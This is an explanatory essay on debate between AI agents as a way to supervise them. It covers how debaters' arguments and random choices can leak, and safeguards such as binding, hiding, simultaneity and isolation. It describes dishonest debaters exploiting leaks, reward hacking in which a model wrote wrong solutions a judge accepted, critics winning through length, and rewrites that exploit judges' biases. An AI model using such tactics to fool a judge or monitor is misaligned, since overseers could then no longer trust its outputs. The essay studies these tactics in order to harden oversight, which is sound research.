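# Keeping debating AI agents' arguments secret until they are committed

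## How debate between AI agents works and what can leak

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI agents argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which agent is right. An agent earns a reward only if it wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training systems whose answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the field that studies forms of supervision that keep working when models become more capable than the people supervising them. The rules of a debate also determine, sometimes only implicitly, what information each agent has about the other when it speaks.

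### The rules of the game

In the original form of debate, both agents receive a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The reward is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

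Suppose a company wants to know whether it can end its three-year software contract early. One agent, Alice, answers yes. She cites clause 12, which lets the customer leave if the supplier misses its uptime target two quarters in a row, as it did in spring and summer. The other agent, Bob, answers no. He says that Schedule 4 excludes planned maintenance from downtime, and that without those hours the supplier met its summer target. Alice replies that an amendment deleted the maintenance exception before the summer began. The judge has not read the 200-page contract but can look up one amendment and check its date. Alice is the honest debater because she defends the correct answer, and Bob is the dishonest one.

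The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Bob has to keep his story consistent with every clause Alice might bring up, while Alice needs only one clause that contradicts it. If the claim holds, agents trained to win should gradually become more honest, because honesty wins. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can settle whether it holds for a given kind of question and judge.

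There is also a theoretical argument for debate. Let H be a judge that can perform only quick (polynomial-time) checks. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice wins if she has a statement x that survives every reply y Bob could make, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. With more turns, up to a number that grows polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can lead such a judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. In the formula, y comes after x because Bob reads Alice's statement before he replies. Reading what an opponent has submitted is therefore part of this version of the game, and a leak means seeing words the opponent has not yet submitted.

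Many papers use the word "debate" for a cooperative method in which several models discuss the same task and try to solve it together. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 141 studies of this kind. The agents typically read one another's messages word for word and then vote. They share a goal, and the method is meant to work by having them read each other's answers. Adversarial debate, the subject here, differs in its reward, because anything that helps Bob hurts Alice. Having a judge does not distinguish the two kinds, since some cooperative systems have one too.

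The choice between the two is not obvious. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) kept the alternating format but studied how fast the debaters learn what the judge will accept. They constructed problems that opposed debaters never learn to answer correctly, but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

### Where debate stands in 2026

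Debate now works as a training method, at least in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model both to solve problems as a generator and to attack the solutions as a critic, with a weaker model as judge. They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge scores the solution without a critic. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the small gain because on tasks without an answer key nobody can see the peak and stop training there. The result depended on a word limit for the critic. In early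 runs without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length.

How much a debate helps the judge varies a good deal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, whereas arguments from a single AI advocate did not improve it. The study was designed so that about half of the judges started with a false belief. The debates improved people's judgments but did not make them reliable, since 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. AI judges showed no consistent gain.

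One reason for the unevenness may be the quality of the critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on coding and logic problems. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

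*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical protocol in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, provided the question can be broken into sub-claims in a way that tolerates a few errors. The larger goal is a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system will not cause serious harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues) outlines one for an AI research agent inside an AI company. The argument works only if playing the debate game well implies that the agent is mostly honest, and establishing that still depends on unsolved research problems.

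### Integrity of the outcome

A debate has integrity of outcome when the verdict depends on the merits of the arguments and not on who saw what first. The contract debate could be run in two versions with the same agents, contract and judge, where the only difference is that Bob reads Alice's notes beforehand in the second. If Bob wins more often in the second version, his access to the notes has given him an advantage unrelated to the merits of his case.

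Whether an argument leaks is a separate question from whether the verdict is correct. A judge can misread the amendment and find for Bob in a debate where nothing leaked, and Alice may win even though Bob read her notes. Things other than merit can also sway a verdict without any leak. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people AI debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon or length. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a weaker effect.

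The rules can also favour one side. In a sequential turn, the rules let the second debater read the first one's statement before replying. Carro and colleagues avoided that format because earlier work had found that judges could lean towards whoever spoke second.

A leak that lets the wrong side win a single debate affects only that debate, but in training, a few wrong verdicts can lead to many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some problems, a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, yet k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, k wrong labels lead to only about k extra mistakes over the long run. The theorem covers judging errors of any origin, including those caused by leaks.

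### What an agent could learn too early

The opponent, the judge, or the platform operator (whoever runs the models and passes messages between them) might obtain material too early. The operator usually holds everything, so the practical worry is often that material will leak from the operator's system to the opponent.

The simplest thing to leak is an agent's chosen answer, which its opponent can use. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a debate in which agents answer one after another and each sees all the earlier answers. If the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong, but the truth is slightly easier to support with evidence, they all give the correct answer when their number is even and the wrong answer when it is odd. This happens because each agent counts the answers already given, works out which side will end up winning, and joins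 it. The model is stylised, with two possible answers and perfectly rational agents.

A draft argument can reach the opponent through a simple software error. Elasky and colleagues ran rounds in which neither debater saw the other's speech for that round. The software can generate the two speeches one after the other, as long as it leaves the first out of the second model's input. If it includes that speech by mistake, Bob receives Alice's opening on clause 12 before writing his own. Showing the judge a draft early is also a problem, because Alice may later drop a point that has already influenced the judge.

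Private reasoning is the text or internal computation that an agent produces before it submits anything. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, each debater wrote out a chain of thought that neither the judge nor the other player could see. The training system had access to it and penalised debaters whose reasoning lacked the required format. In the contract case, Bob's private reasoning might contain "the amendment defeats this, so avoid dates". Alice could win at once by quoting this to the judge, which is why some researchers regard access to an opponent's reasoning as a benefit.

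When one debater spot-checks the other, the check depends on random choices that the other can't predict. In an example from Li and colleagues, a debater defends a conclusion that stands if most published papers in a field support it, and claims that two thirds of them do. If the conclusion is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the debater has misreported at least one sixth of the papers in the field. The opponent picks a paper at random from the supposed two thirds and challenges it. The chance of hitting a false report is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four, and ten independent picks will hit at least one about 94% of the time. But if the first debater learns the picks in advance, from the opponent's notes or the operator's random number generator, it can report truthfully on those papers and lie only about others, and the chance of detection falls to zero.

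One remedy is to stop either side from controlling the draw. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an earlier protocol in which each debater gets a random number from an independent copy of its opponent. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The result is uniformly random as long as at least one of the numbers is uniformly random and the two are independent.

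An opponent may also know an agent's policy (the rule, set by its weights and instructions, for choosing what to say), often by design. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both debaters, because an agent much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model for both roles. If Bob can run extra copies of that model, he can generate twenty openings that Alice might give on the contract and prepare a reply to each, though he still does not know which one she will choose. The operator, who stores the weights, could do the same for either side.

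Finally, a debater might learn its questions in advance from the judge, the operator or the opponent's notes. Alice plans to ask Bob for the date of the version of Schedule 4 he relies on. If Bob learns this before he speaks, he can build his case on something other than Schedule 4. The danger is greatest in cross-examination, where one debater questions copies of the other. Carro and colleagues took a similar precaution with judges by recording each judge's beliefs beforehand and withholding them from the debaters.

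### Binding, hiding, simultaneity and isolation

Four safeguards address these leaks, and each does a different job.

Binding means that Alice cannot change her answer after committing to it. Once she has submitted "yes, under clause 12", she cannot switch to clause 20 when Bob produces Schedule 4. Binding does not keep her answer secret, since she can commit to it by announcing it to the whole room. It can still be useful without secrecy. In a small image-recognition experiment by Irving and colleagues, liars won far less often when they had to fix their answer first.

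A commitment scheme is a cryptographic protocol in which an agent commits to a message and opens it later. It is hiding, meaning that Bob learns nothing about Alice's submission until she opens it, and binding, meaning that Alice cannot change her submission after committing to it. Hiding does not guarantee binding. If Alice locks her notes in a drawer and keeps the key, Bob cannot read them, but she can still swap the pages.

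In a simultaneous debate, Alice and Bob both submit opening statements before either reads the other's. Once both statements are in, each may read the other's in full. This order has to be enforced, which could be done by an operator both sides trust or by a commitment scheme.

Isolation limits what an agent can reach or remember. Suppose Alice wants to know what Bob means by "planned maintenance". She asks a copy of Bob saved before the argument about Schedule 4 began, and that copy cannot adjust its definition to suit an argument it has never seen. Isolation also covers the agents' files and working memory during preparation, because sealing Alice's finished statement does little good if Bob could read her files while she was writing it.

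## What an opponent gains from seeing a plan or a move

How much a leak harms Alice depends on whether Bob discovers her policy, which sets how likely she is to choose each argument, or the argument she has chosen for this debate. The two discoveries have very different consequences in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides.

### Matching pennies

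Two players, Even and Odd, each hide a penny, heads or tails up, then reveal them at the same time. Even wins a point from Odd if the pennies match and loses a point to Odd if they differ. A predictable player loses, so each player's best plan is to toss the coin. Tossing the coin is a mixed strategy, a plan that assigns a probability to each possible move. When both players toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing plan alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium.

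Odd can announce this plan at no cost. Against a fair coin Even wins half the games whether he plays heads or tails, so knowing the plan does not help him choose. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved, extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, write it as

max_x min_y xᵀAy = V = min_y max_x xᵀAy

Here A is the table of the first player's payoffs, and x and y are the two players' mixed strategies. On the left, the first player fixes x and the second chooses y knowing x. On the right, the order is reversed. Both orders give the same number V, the value of the game, so a player with an optimal mixed strategy has no reason to hide it.

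The theorem covers only an opponent who sees the probabilities. Even wins every game if he sees Odd's coin after the toss. Karlin and Peres describe a less extreme game in which one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what is there. The hider's best plan is to use the left hand two thirds of the time. The chooser then expects 2/3 of a coin from either hand, even if she knows the plan. If she could see the coins, she would collect one coin two thirds of the time and two coins otherwise, for an average of 4/3, twice as much. A hider who expected her to look would always hide the single coin and lose only one coin per game.

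Many leaks are only hints. If Even reads Odd's coin correctly with probability p, he wins a point with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, so his expected gain is 2p − 1. At p = 0.6 he gains 0.2 points a game on average, and his win rate rises from 50% to 60%. An unseen fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty, and a hint that is right 60% of the time leaves −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits, so only about 0.03 bits have leaked. For small leaks the gain grows with the square root of the information leaked, so cutting a leak to a quarter of its size only halves the opponent's gain.

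How a leak is spread over many games also matters. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) studies players who have too few random bits to toss a fresh coin in every round. If a player has a fraction γ fewer bits than rounds, an opponent can win at least γ points a round on average by listing every sequence the player might still be following and betting on the next move that most of them share. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) extends the result to any strategy whose total uncertainty falls short by that fraction.

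That figure is a minimum, and an opponent gains much more from a steady hint. Suppose about three bits leak over 100 rounds. If they reveal three coins completely, the opponent wins those three rounds, breaks even on the rest, and finishes about 3 points ahead. If they instead provide a hint in every round that is right 60% of the time, the opponent finishes about 20 points ahead. A faint signal in every debate of a long series can therefore do more damage than an occasional complete leak.

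A player with a limited number of random bits can use them to generate a longer sequence that looks random. Budinich and Fortnow show that when both players are limited to polynomial-time computation, a short random seed is enough for a near-equilibrium if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The player feeds the seed into a generator whose output the opponent cannot tell from real coin tosses. But an opponent who obtains the seed can compute every later move, so a debater that draws its spot checks this way must keep the seed as secret as the checks.

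### Games that end in a win or a loss

*Adversarial Leakage in Games*, by Alon, Emek and colleagues, analyses leaks in games that, like most debates, have a winner and a loser. In their model, the opponent knows the player's mixed strategy and may ask a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about the move the player has drawn from it. If the player would win with probability q when nothing leaks, one answer reduces that probability to q² or less.

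Suppose a player can guarantee a win with probability at most q when nothing leaks. Then whatever mixed strategy the player uses, the opponent has a reply that beats the drawn move with probability at least 1 − q. The opponent asks whether this reply beats the drawn move. If it does, the opponent uses it and wins. If not, the opponent chooses the best reply to the remaining moves, and the player again wins with probability at most q. The player's overall chance of winning is therefore at most q², and each further question squares this bound again. A player who wins 90% of games without a leak wins at most 81% after one answer and 43% after three.

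The opponent does less well if it has to fix its questions before the player chooses a strategy, because the player can then plan around them. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) illustrates such planning with a small example in which a defender has two guards for four targets and an attacker picks one target. With the best random plan and no leak, the defender's expected score is 0. One version of that plan guards targets 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time, and targets 3 and 4 otherwise. If the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard, it knows where both guards are, and the defender's expected score falls to −4/3.

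The best plan for this situation scores −1/3. It always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking, and it places the second guard at random. The drawback is that the plan would score −1/3 even if the attacker saw nothing. By the same reasoning, if Alice knows that Bob can see whether she has looked up the amendment to the contract, she should look it up every time.

### Two lies and one rebuttal

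In the contract debate, suppose Bob has two false stories. He can claim that Schedule 4 excludes planned maintenance, which the amendment disproves, or that the customer gave notice too late, which a delivery receipt disproves. Alice has time to find only one of these documents before the debate begins, and she cannot look for the other afterward. She wins if she has the document that disproves Bob's story and loses otherwise.

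This is matching pennies with Alice as Even. Each side does best by choosing at random, so Alice wins half the time. If Bob's choice of story leaks to her, she finds the right document and always wins. If her preparation leaks to him, he tells the other story and she always loses. Each leak is one bit, but they have opposite effects on the verdict. A rule that kept everything secret would protect Bob's lie as well as Alice's preparation.

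The balance changes with more lies or more time. The table shows Alice's chance of winning when Bob has eight possible lies and both sides choose at random.

| Rebuttals Alice can prepare | No leak | Bob's lie leaks to Alice | Alice's preparation leaks to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

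When Alice can prepare very little, she can gain far more from seeing Bob's lie than she could lose by showing her preparation. When she can prepare for nearly everything, almost all the danger comes from showing her preparation, because Bob needs to find only one gap. Partial leaks also matter. Alon and colleagues analyse a game with the structure of the first row, in which each yes-or-no fact Alice learns about the lie doubles her chance of success, from 12.5% to 25%, then 50%, then 100%.

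A leak can also change whether lying is Bob's better strategy. Suppose Bob may also give the correct answer, and the judge tosses a coin when both debaters agree. Against an honest Alice with seven rebuttals, Bob wins 12.5% of the time if he lies and 50% if he tells the truth, so training would push him towards honesty. If he can see which rebuttal she lacks, he always wins by lying, so training would push him towards lying.

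All of this assumes that the leaked plan is genuine and final. If Bob suspects that Alice reads his notes, he can write down the maintenance story and then argue about the notice period, unless some rule binds him to what he wrote. Alice can also reveal that she has seen his plan by acting on it. Karlin and Peres describe a game in which a coin toss decides the payoffs and only one player learns the result, but she has to move first. If she always plays the move that suits the toss, her opponent can infer the result and hold her to 1.5 points, which is less than the 2.5 she gets by ignoring what she knows. Alice would face a similar choice in a long series of debates, because Bob could infer the leak if she always arrived with exactly the right document.

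### The argument that truth needs no secrecy

There is a serious argument that none of this should matter in a good debate. It has three premises:

1. The honest debater has an argument that beats every possible reply.
2. The honest debater can find that argument.
3. The judge recognises that it wins.

If all three are true, Alice wins no matter what Bob knows, because an argument that beats every reply also beats any reply he could prepare by studying her notes. The last row of the table is an example.

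The argument holds without qualification for players with unlimited computation in a turn-based game with perfect information, where each player sees every earlier move and nothing is hidden. Such players can work backwards from the last turn. For every possible exchange up to that point, they work out whether the last speaker has a winning statement, then do the same for the turn before, and so on back to the opening. At each turn the speaker has a best statement that does not depend on chance, so Alice's notes need not contain any secret random choices. Bob gains nothing from reading them because he could have done the same analysis himself.

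A saddle point in a payoff table is an entry that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Karlin and Peres give a table in which the first player's payoffs are 2 and 3 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The first player can guarantee at least 2 by choosing the top row, and the second player can limit the loss to 2 by choosing the left column. Neither would change their choice after seeing the other's. Matching pennies has no saddle point, so the drawn coin is worth hiding.

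Even when Alice is right, the debate may be too short for her to show it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, consider a claim that is true only if every fact on a list is true, where each statement can establish one fact. Suppose there are ten facts, Alice has five turns, and the judge initially thinks each fact is as likely to be false as true. After Alice establishes five facts, the judge still gives her claim only a 1 in 32 chance of being true. Bob only has to avoid confirming the other five. Keeping her arguments secret would not fix this failure of debate, because Bob wins without knowing anything about her plans.

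**Can the honest debater find it?** Secrecy starts to matter here. Irving and colleagues note that limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. Chess players see the whole board, but they would still benefit from seeing an opponent's analysis because no one can calculate every possibility. A debater's notes would likewise give the opponent the results of work it could not do itself. The opponent in Budinich and Fortnow's proof can predict a player's moves only by working through every sequence the player's random bits could produce, which is impractical in a long game, but a leak would give it the prediction directly.

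Preparation time is a separate limit. In the two-lies game, each rebuttal is easy to find, but Alice loses because she has time for only one. Kovařík and Carey show how a dishonest debater, Bob, can also exploit limited time during the debate itself. He keeps raising serious-sounding objections that each take one turn to state but several to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience. If he has read Alice's preparation, he can choose the objections she is least ready for.

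**Does the judge recognise good evidence?** Judges often do not, as was the case for many of the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Suppose that in the two-lies game Alice wins with probability s when she has the right document and r when she does not. With no leak she wins (s + r)/2 of the time, which is 55% if s = 80% and r = 30%. She wins with probability s if Bob's lie leaks and r if her preparation leaks. Each leak moves her chances by half the gap between s and r, or 25 percentage points in this example, so leaks matter most when the judge responds strongly to good evidence. If the judge is guessing, s equals r and leaks of this kind change nothing.

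If the judge is fallible, a debater who obtained its opponent's draft early could also test replies on a simulated judge until one succeeded, much as Liu and colleagues selected their rewritten speeches. Alice's argument could then lose to that reply even if it were correct and complete.

The argument against secrecy is therefore sound for an ideal debate, but it is weakest for the debates people need most, which are about questions too large for the debaters to prepare fully and too hard for the judge to assess reliably. More capable debaters bring the second premise closer to being true, but not the third.

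### Kovařík and Carey's model of debate

Kovařík and Carey's model helps show which parts of a debate a leak can harm even when both debaters play perfectly. Both debaters know the facts, choose their answers simultaneously, and then take turns making arguments. The judge may check one piece of evidence before rewarding them. The arguing stage is a turn-based game of perfect information, so ideal debaters need no secrets there. The answering stage resembles matching pennies, since each debater chooses without seeing the other's choice. Kovařík and Carey list as an extension a version in which one debater sees the other's answer first, and we can use the simpler game they analyse to work out what would change.

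In that game, called feature debate, each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. Each argument reveals one true fact about the world. After a fixed number of arguments, the judge forms a final estimate. Each debater loses reward in proportion to the distance between its own answer and that estimate, and gains reward in proportion to the other debater's distance. The debater with the higher answer reveals facts that raise the estimate, and the other reveals facts that lower it.

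The last speaker has an advantage because nobody can respond. If the debater arguing for the lower number speaks last, the estimate ends at some low point L, say 0.3. If the other debater speaks last, it ends at a high point U, say 0.7. When the judge picks the speaking order at random after the answers are in, any answer between L and U is optimal, whatever the opponent has answered, so Alice gains nothing from seeing the opponent's answer.

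The result is different if the order is fixed in advance and Bob speaks second. As long as both answers lie between 0.3 and 0.7, his reward equals the distance between them, so he wants to be far from Alice and she wants to be close to him. Kovařík and Carey find that his best plan is to choose 0.3 or 0.7 by tossing a coin. Alice can answer 0.5, which gives Bob a reward of 0.2 whether or not he sees her answer before giving his. But if she sees his answer first, she copies it and his reward falls to zero. Only Alice gains from a leak, because only Bob's answer depends on a secret coin toss.

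Alice could also toss her own coin between 0.3 and 0.7, which is as good as answering 0.5 only while her answer stays secret. If Bob sees the result of her toss, he picks the other number and earns 0.4, twice what he would get against 0.5. When a debater has a fixed plan and a random plan of equal value, the fixed one is safer against leaks.

The size of the interval from L to U depends on the question. When each fact is independent evidence, as with separate pros and cons of buying a car, the speaking order doesn't affect the judge's final estimate. L and U are then equal, there is only one best answer, and a debater gains nothing from the speaking order or from seeing an answer early. For the worst questions, where every new fact reverses the judge's view, the interval runs from 0 to 1. The worst-case error in the final answer is at least half the length of the interval, so Kovařík and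 Carey suggest reversing the speaking order as a test. If that changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that debaters in feature debate cannot lie about individual facts, know all of them, and never run out of preparation time. The leaks found in this model matter even between perfect players, and real debaters have further weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

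### When the opponent has the same weights

Self-play, in which a model trains against itself, lets each debater learn about the other by running copies of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. In some games that require trust, simulation helps both players. In zero-sum games, it never leaves the simulating player worse off in equilibrium and never helps the player being simulated.

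One of their examples has the same structure as a debate with one rebuttal. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to N. The guesser wins a point if the numbers match and loses one if they differ. With N = 8 and random choices, the guesser loses 0.75 points a game on average. With free and perfect simulation, the guesser wins a point every game, so the ability to simulate is worth up to 1.75 points a game.

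Simulating an opponent perfectly includes predicting its random choices, which a copy of its weights alone does not allow. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. If a robot picks each move with probability one third, a player who learns only those probabilities gains nothing, while a player who can predict the robot's random number generator wins every time. The outcome also depends on where the random choice takes place. If the robot's owner secretly picks at random among three robots that can each make only one move, simulating the chosen robot reveals the move.

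Language models can fall into either category. They usually choose each word by sampling from a set of probabilities. If Bob's random numbers are secret and independent of Alice's, her copies of Bob show her his policy but not what he will choose in this debate. If the operator makes the model always choose the most likely word, or gives both debaters the same random seed and the same input, a copy may reproduce Bob's exact statement. The same can happen if Bob's private reasoning leaks after he has settled on a story. He has already made the random choice by then, so a copy that continues from that reasoning will probably tell the same story.

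Letting an opponent know the policy is harmless only if the policy is optimal, and a trained model's policy may not be. Suppose Alice runs twenty copies of Bob and fourteen of them choose the maintenance story. By looking up the amendment, she can expect to win about 70% of the time instead of 50%. Keeping the weights secret can't fully prevent this in training, because a debater that meets the same opponent thousands of times will learn the opponent's habits from the results alone. The remedy is to train until the habits are no longer worth exploiting, and to keep each debate's random choices secret.

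In self-play, each debater can also simulate the other, a case the 2023 theorem does not cover. If both choose without randomness, Alice's copy of Bob may be running a copy of Alice to see which document she will look for, and that copy may be running another copy of Bob. The chain stops when a debater runs out of computing time or must commit to a choice. If both have the same weights, the advantage could go to the debater with the larger computing budget or the later deadline, whether or not it is the honest one.

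## Fixing an answer before the argument starts

Binding debaters to their answers requires only a rule that they can't change an answer once they declare it. Irving and colleagues illustrate the rule with a debate about the best place for a holiday. If Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they argue, but they accept it because they care about the end of training, when both agents should already be using the best arguments they can find.

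Requiring debaters to fix their answers before they argue should hurt liars more than honest debaters. If Bob hasn't committed to an answer and Alice disproves his false one, he can switch to another that fits everything said so far. An honest debater doesn't need to switch if only one answer is correct.

### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw none of it. The debaters took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had 4 or 6. They could reveal only pixels that were part of the pen stroke and could not lie about them. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one.

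The judge was a neural network that scores each of the ten digits. The researchers had trained it on randomly chosen stroke pixels and did not train it further during the debates. On random pixels, it identified the right digit 48.2% of the time with 4 pixels and 59.4% with 6.

The untrained debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. Each debater ran 10,000 trials per move and used the judge to see who would win. The experiment therefore approximates the best possible play against this judge.

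In one version of the game, the liar declares its false digit before the first pixel and wins if the judge scores that digit above the true one. In the other version, the liar declares nothing and wins if the judge's top choice is wrong. This is the same as letting the liar name its digit after the last pixel, when it would pick the false digit the judge scores highest.

The liar could still choose which false digit to declare. For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. Because the search is partly random, taking the best of nine results favours the liar, so they averaged three runs of each game. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rate in the declared version would have been slightly lower, at 83.8% with 4 pixels and 87.7% with 6.

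The table shows how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Lie not declared | Lie declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar declare its answer before the debate cut its average win rate from 40.3% to 14.8% with 4 pixels, and from 25.6% to 11.1% with 6. In this game, the declaration helped the honest debater more than two extra pixels of evidence did, since the liar won less often with 4 pixels and a declared lie than with 6 pixels and an undeclared one.

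The improvement comes from the order in which the players make their choices. Let ℓ be the liar's plan for revealing pixels, h the honest debater's plan, and d the false digit. Write W(ℓ, h, d) when these choices leave d ahead of the true digit. The liar can force a win if

- with declaration: ∃ℓ ∃d ∀h W(ℓ, h, d)
- without declaration: ∃ℓ ∀h ∃d W(ℓ, h, d)

A liar who must declare a digit before the debate starts needs one that works against everything the honest debater might do. Lying is easier without this requirement, because the liar can choose a digit to suit what the honest debater does.

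Irving and colleagues give an example in which the image shows a 5 and the liar has declared it a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no stroke, and the judge correctly chooses 5. Without the declaration, the liar could then have abandoned the 6 and steered the judge towards another digit with strokes in both places.

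Most of the declared lies that still succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues suggest this may be because debaters could not reveal blank pixels, and a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke would disprove the lie. If so, the remedy is a better rule about evidence, because these lies succeed even when the liar cannot change them.

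### The advantage of moving second

With 4 pixels, moving second raised the honest debater's win rate by 17.4 percentage points when the lying debater did not declare its answer beforehand, but by only 2.9 points when it did. With 6 pixels, the increases were 14.1 and 3.0 points.

Some of this narrowing was inevitable, because a debater that already wins 84% of its games has little room to improve. Comparing odds, the ratio of wins to losses, allows for this. Moving second roughly doubled the honest debater's odds when the lie was undeclared. When the lie was declared, moving second raised the odds by about a quarter with 4 pixels and a third with 6.

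Declaring an answer in advance also helped most when the liar moved last. With 4 pixels, it raised the honest debater's win rate by 32.8 points when the liar moved last and by 18.3 points when the honest debater did. Without a declared answer, a liar who moves last can choose both its final pixel and its lie after seeing all of the honest debater's evidence.

Irving and colleagues use a strategy-stealing argument to explain why moving second is an advantage. Suppose the honest debater has a plan that always wins when it moves first. It can follow the same plan when it moves second by staying one step behind:

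1. The liar reveals a pixel. The honest debater ignores it and reveals the first pixel in its plan.
2. The liar reveals another pixel. The honest debater ignores this one too, but now treats the liar's earlier pixel as the reply to its own, and plays the plan's next move.
3. The two continue in this way until the end, when the liar's last pixel counts as its final reply.

The judge then sees the same pixels as in a game that the honest debater started, which the plan always wins. If the liar has already revealed a pixel the plan calls for, the honest debater can reveal any other pixel and treat it as the liar's. The same reasoning works for a liar with a winning plan.

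The argument depends on the judge seeing only the finished set of pixels, with no record of who revealed which or in what order. It doesn't apply to debates in language, where the judge reads statements in sequence and their order can matter.

Strategy stealing shows that moving second never hurts a perfect player, but not how large the advantage is. When other researchers repeated the experiment with searches of different strengths, the advantage was very large for weak players and mostly disappeared for strong ones. They suspected that the search is easier when it has to look fewer moves ahead. This result is uncertain because they tested their strongest players on only 100 images, but part of the 17.4 points may come from the limits of the search.

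### Why the experiment supports binding but not hiding

The liar declared its digit publicly, so in each of the nine games the honest debater knew from the start which false digit it had to rule out. The liar also knew the honest debater's digit, since both could see the image. The experiment is therefore evidence for binding but not for hiding.

Suppose instead that the liar sealed its digit in an envelope and opened it after the last pixel. The liar could no longer adapt its lie, but the honest debater would not know which lie to prepare for. Between perfect players, the honest debater would win no more often than when the lie is public, because knowing the lie never hurts. It would win no less often than when the lie is undeclared, because a liar who chooses at the end can always choose the digit it would have sealed. The honest debater's win rate should therefore fall roughly between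 59.7% and 85.2% with 4 pixels, and between 74.4% and 88.9% with 6.

Binding a liar to one answer also helps more when there are more false answers to choose from. A liar in the MNIST debate has nine, but in the contract debate Bob can only answer "no". Binding him to that answer achieves little, because he can defend it with the maintenance exception and then switch to late notice when Alice produces the amendment. To stop him, the rules would have to make him declare his grounds as well as his answer.

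If Alice also has to declare her answer and grounds before the argument starts, doing so publicly puts her at a disadvantage too. If she announces "yes, under clause 12" first, Bob can prepare against it before choosing his own grounds. The debaters can avoid this by sealing their declarations cryptographically and opening them together.

### When both agents name the same answer

The MNIST experiment assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. In real training nobody knows which answer is correct, so the rules should usually let each agent choose its answer freely, and both may choose the same one. Declaring answers early can then cause a different problem.

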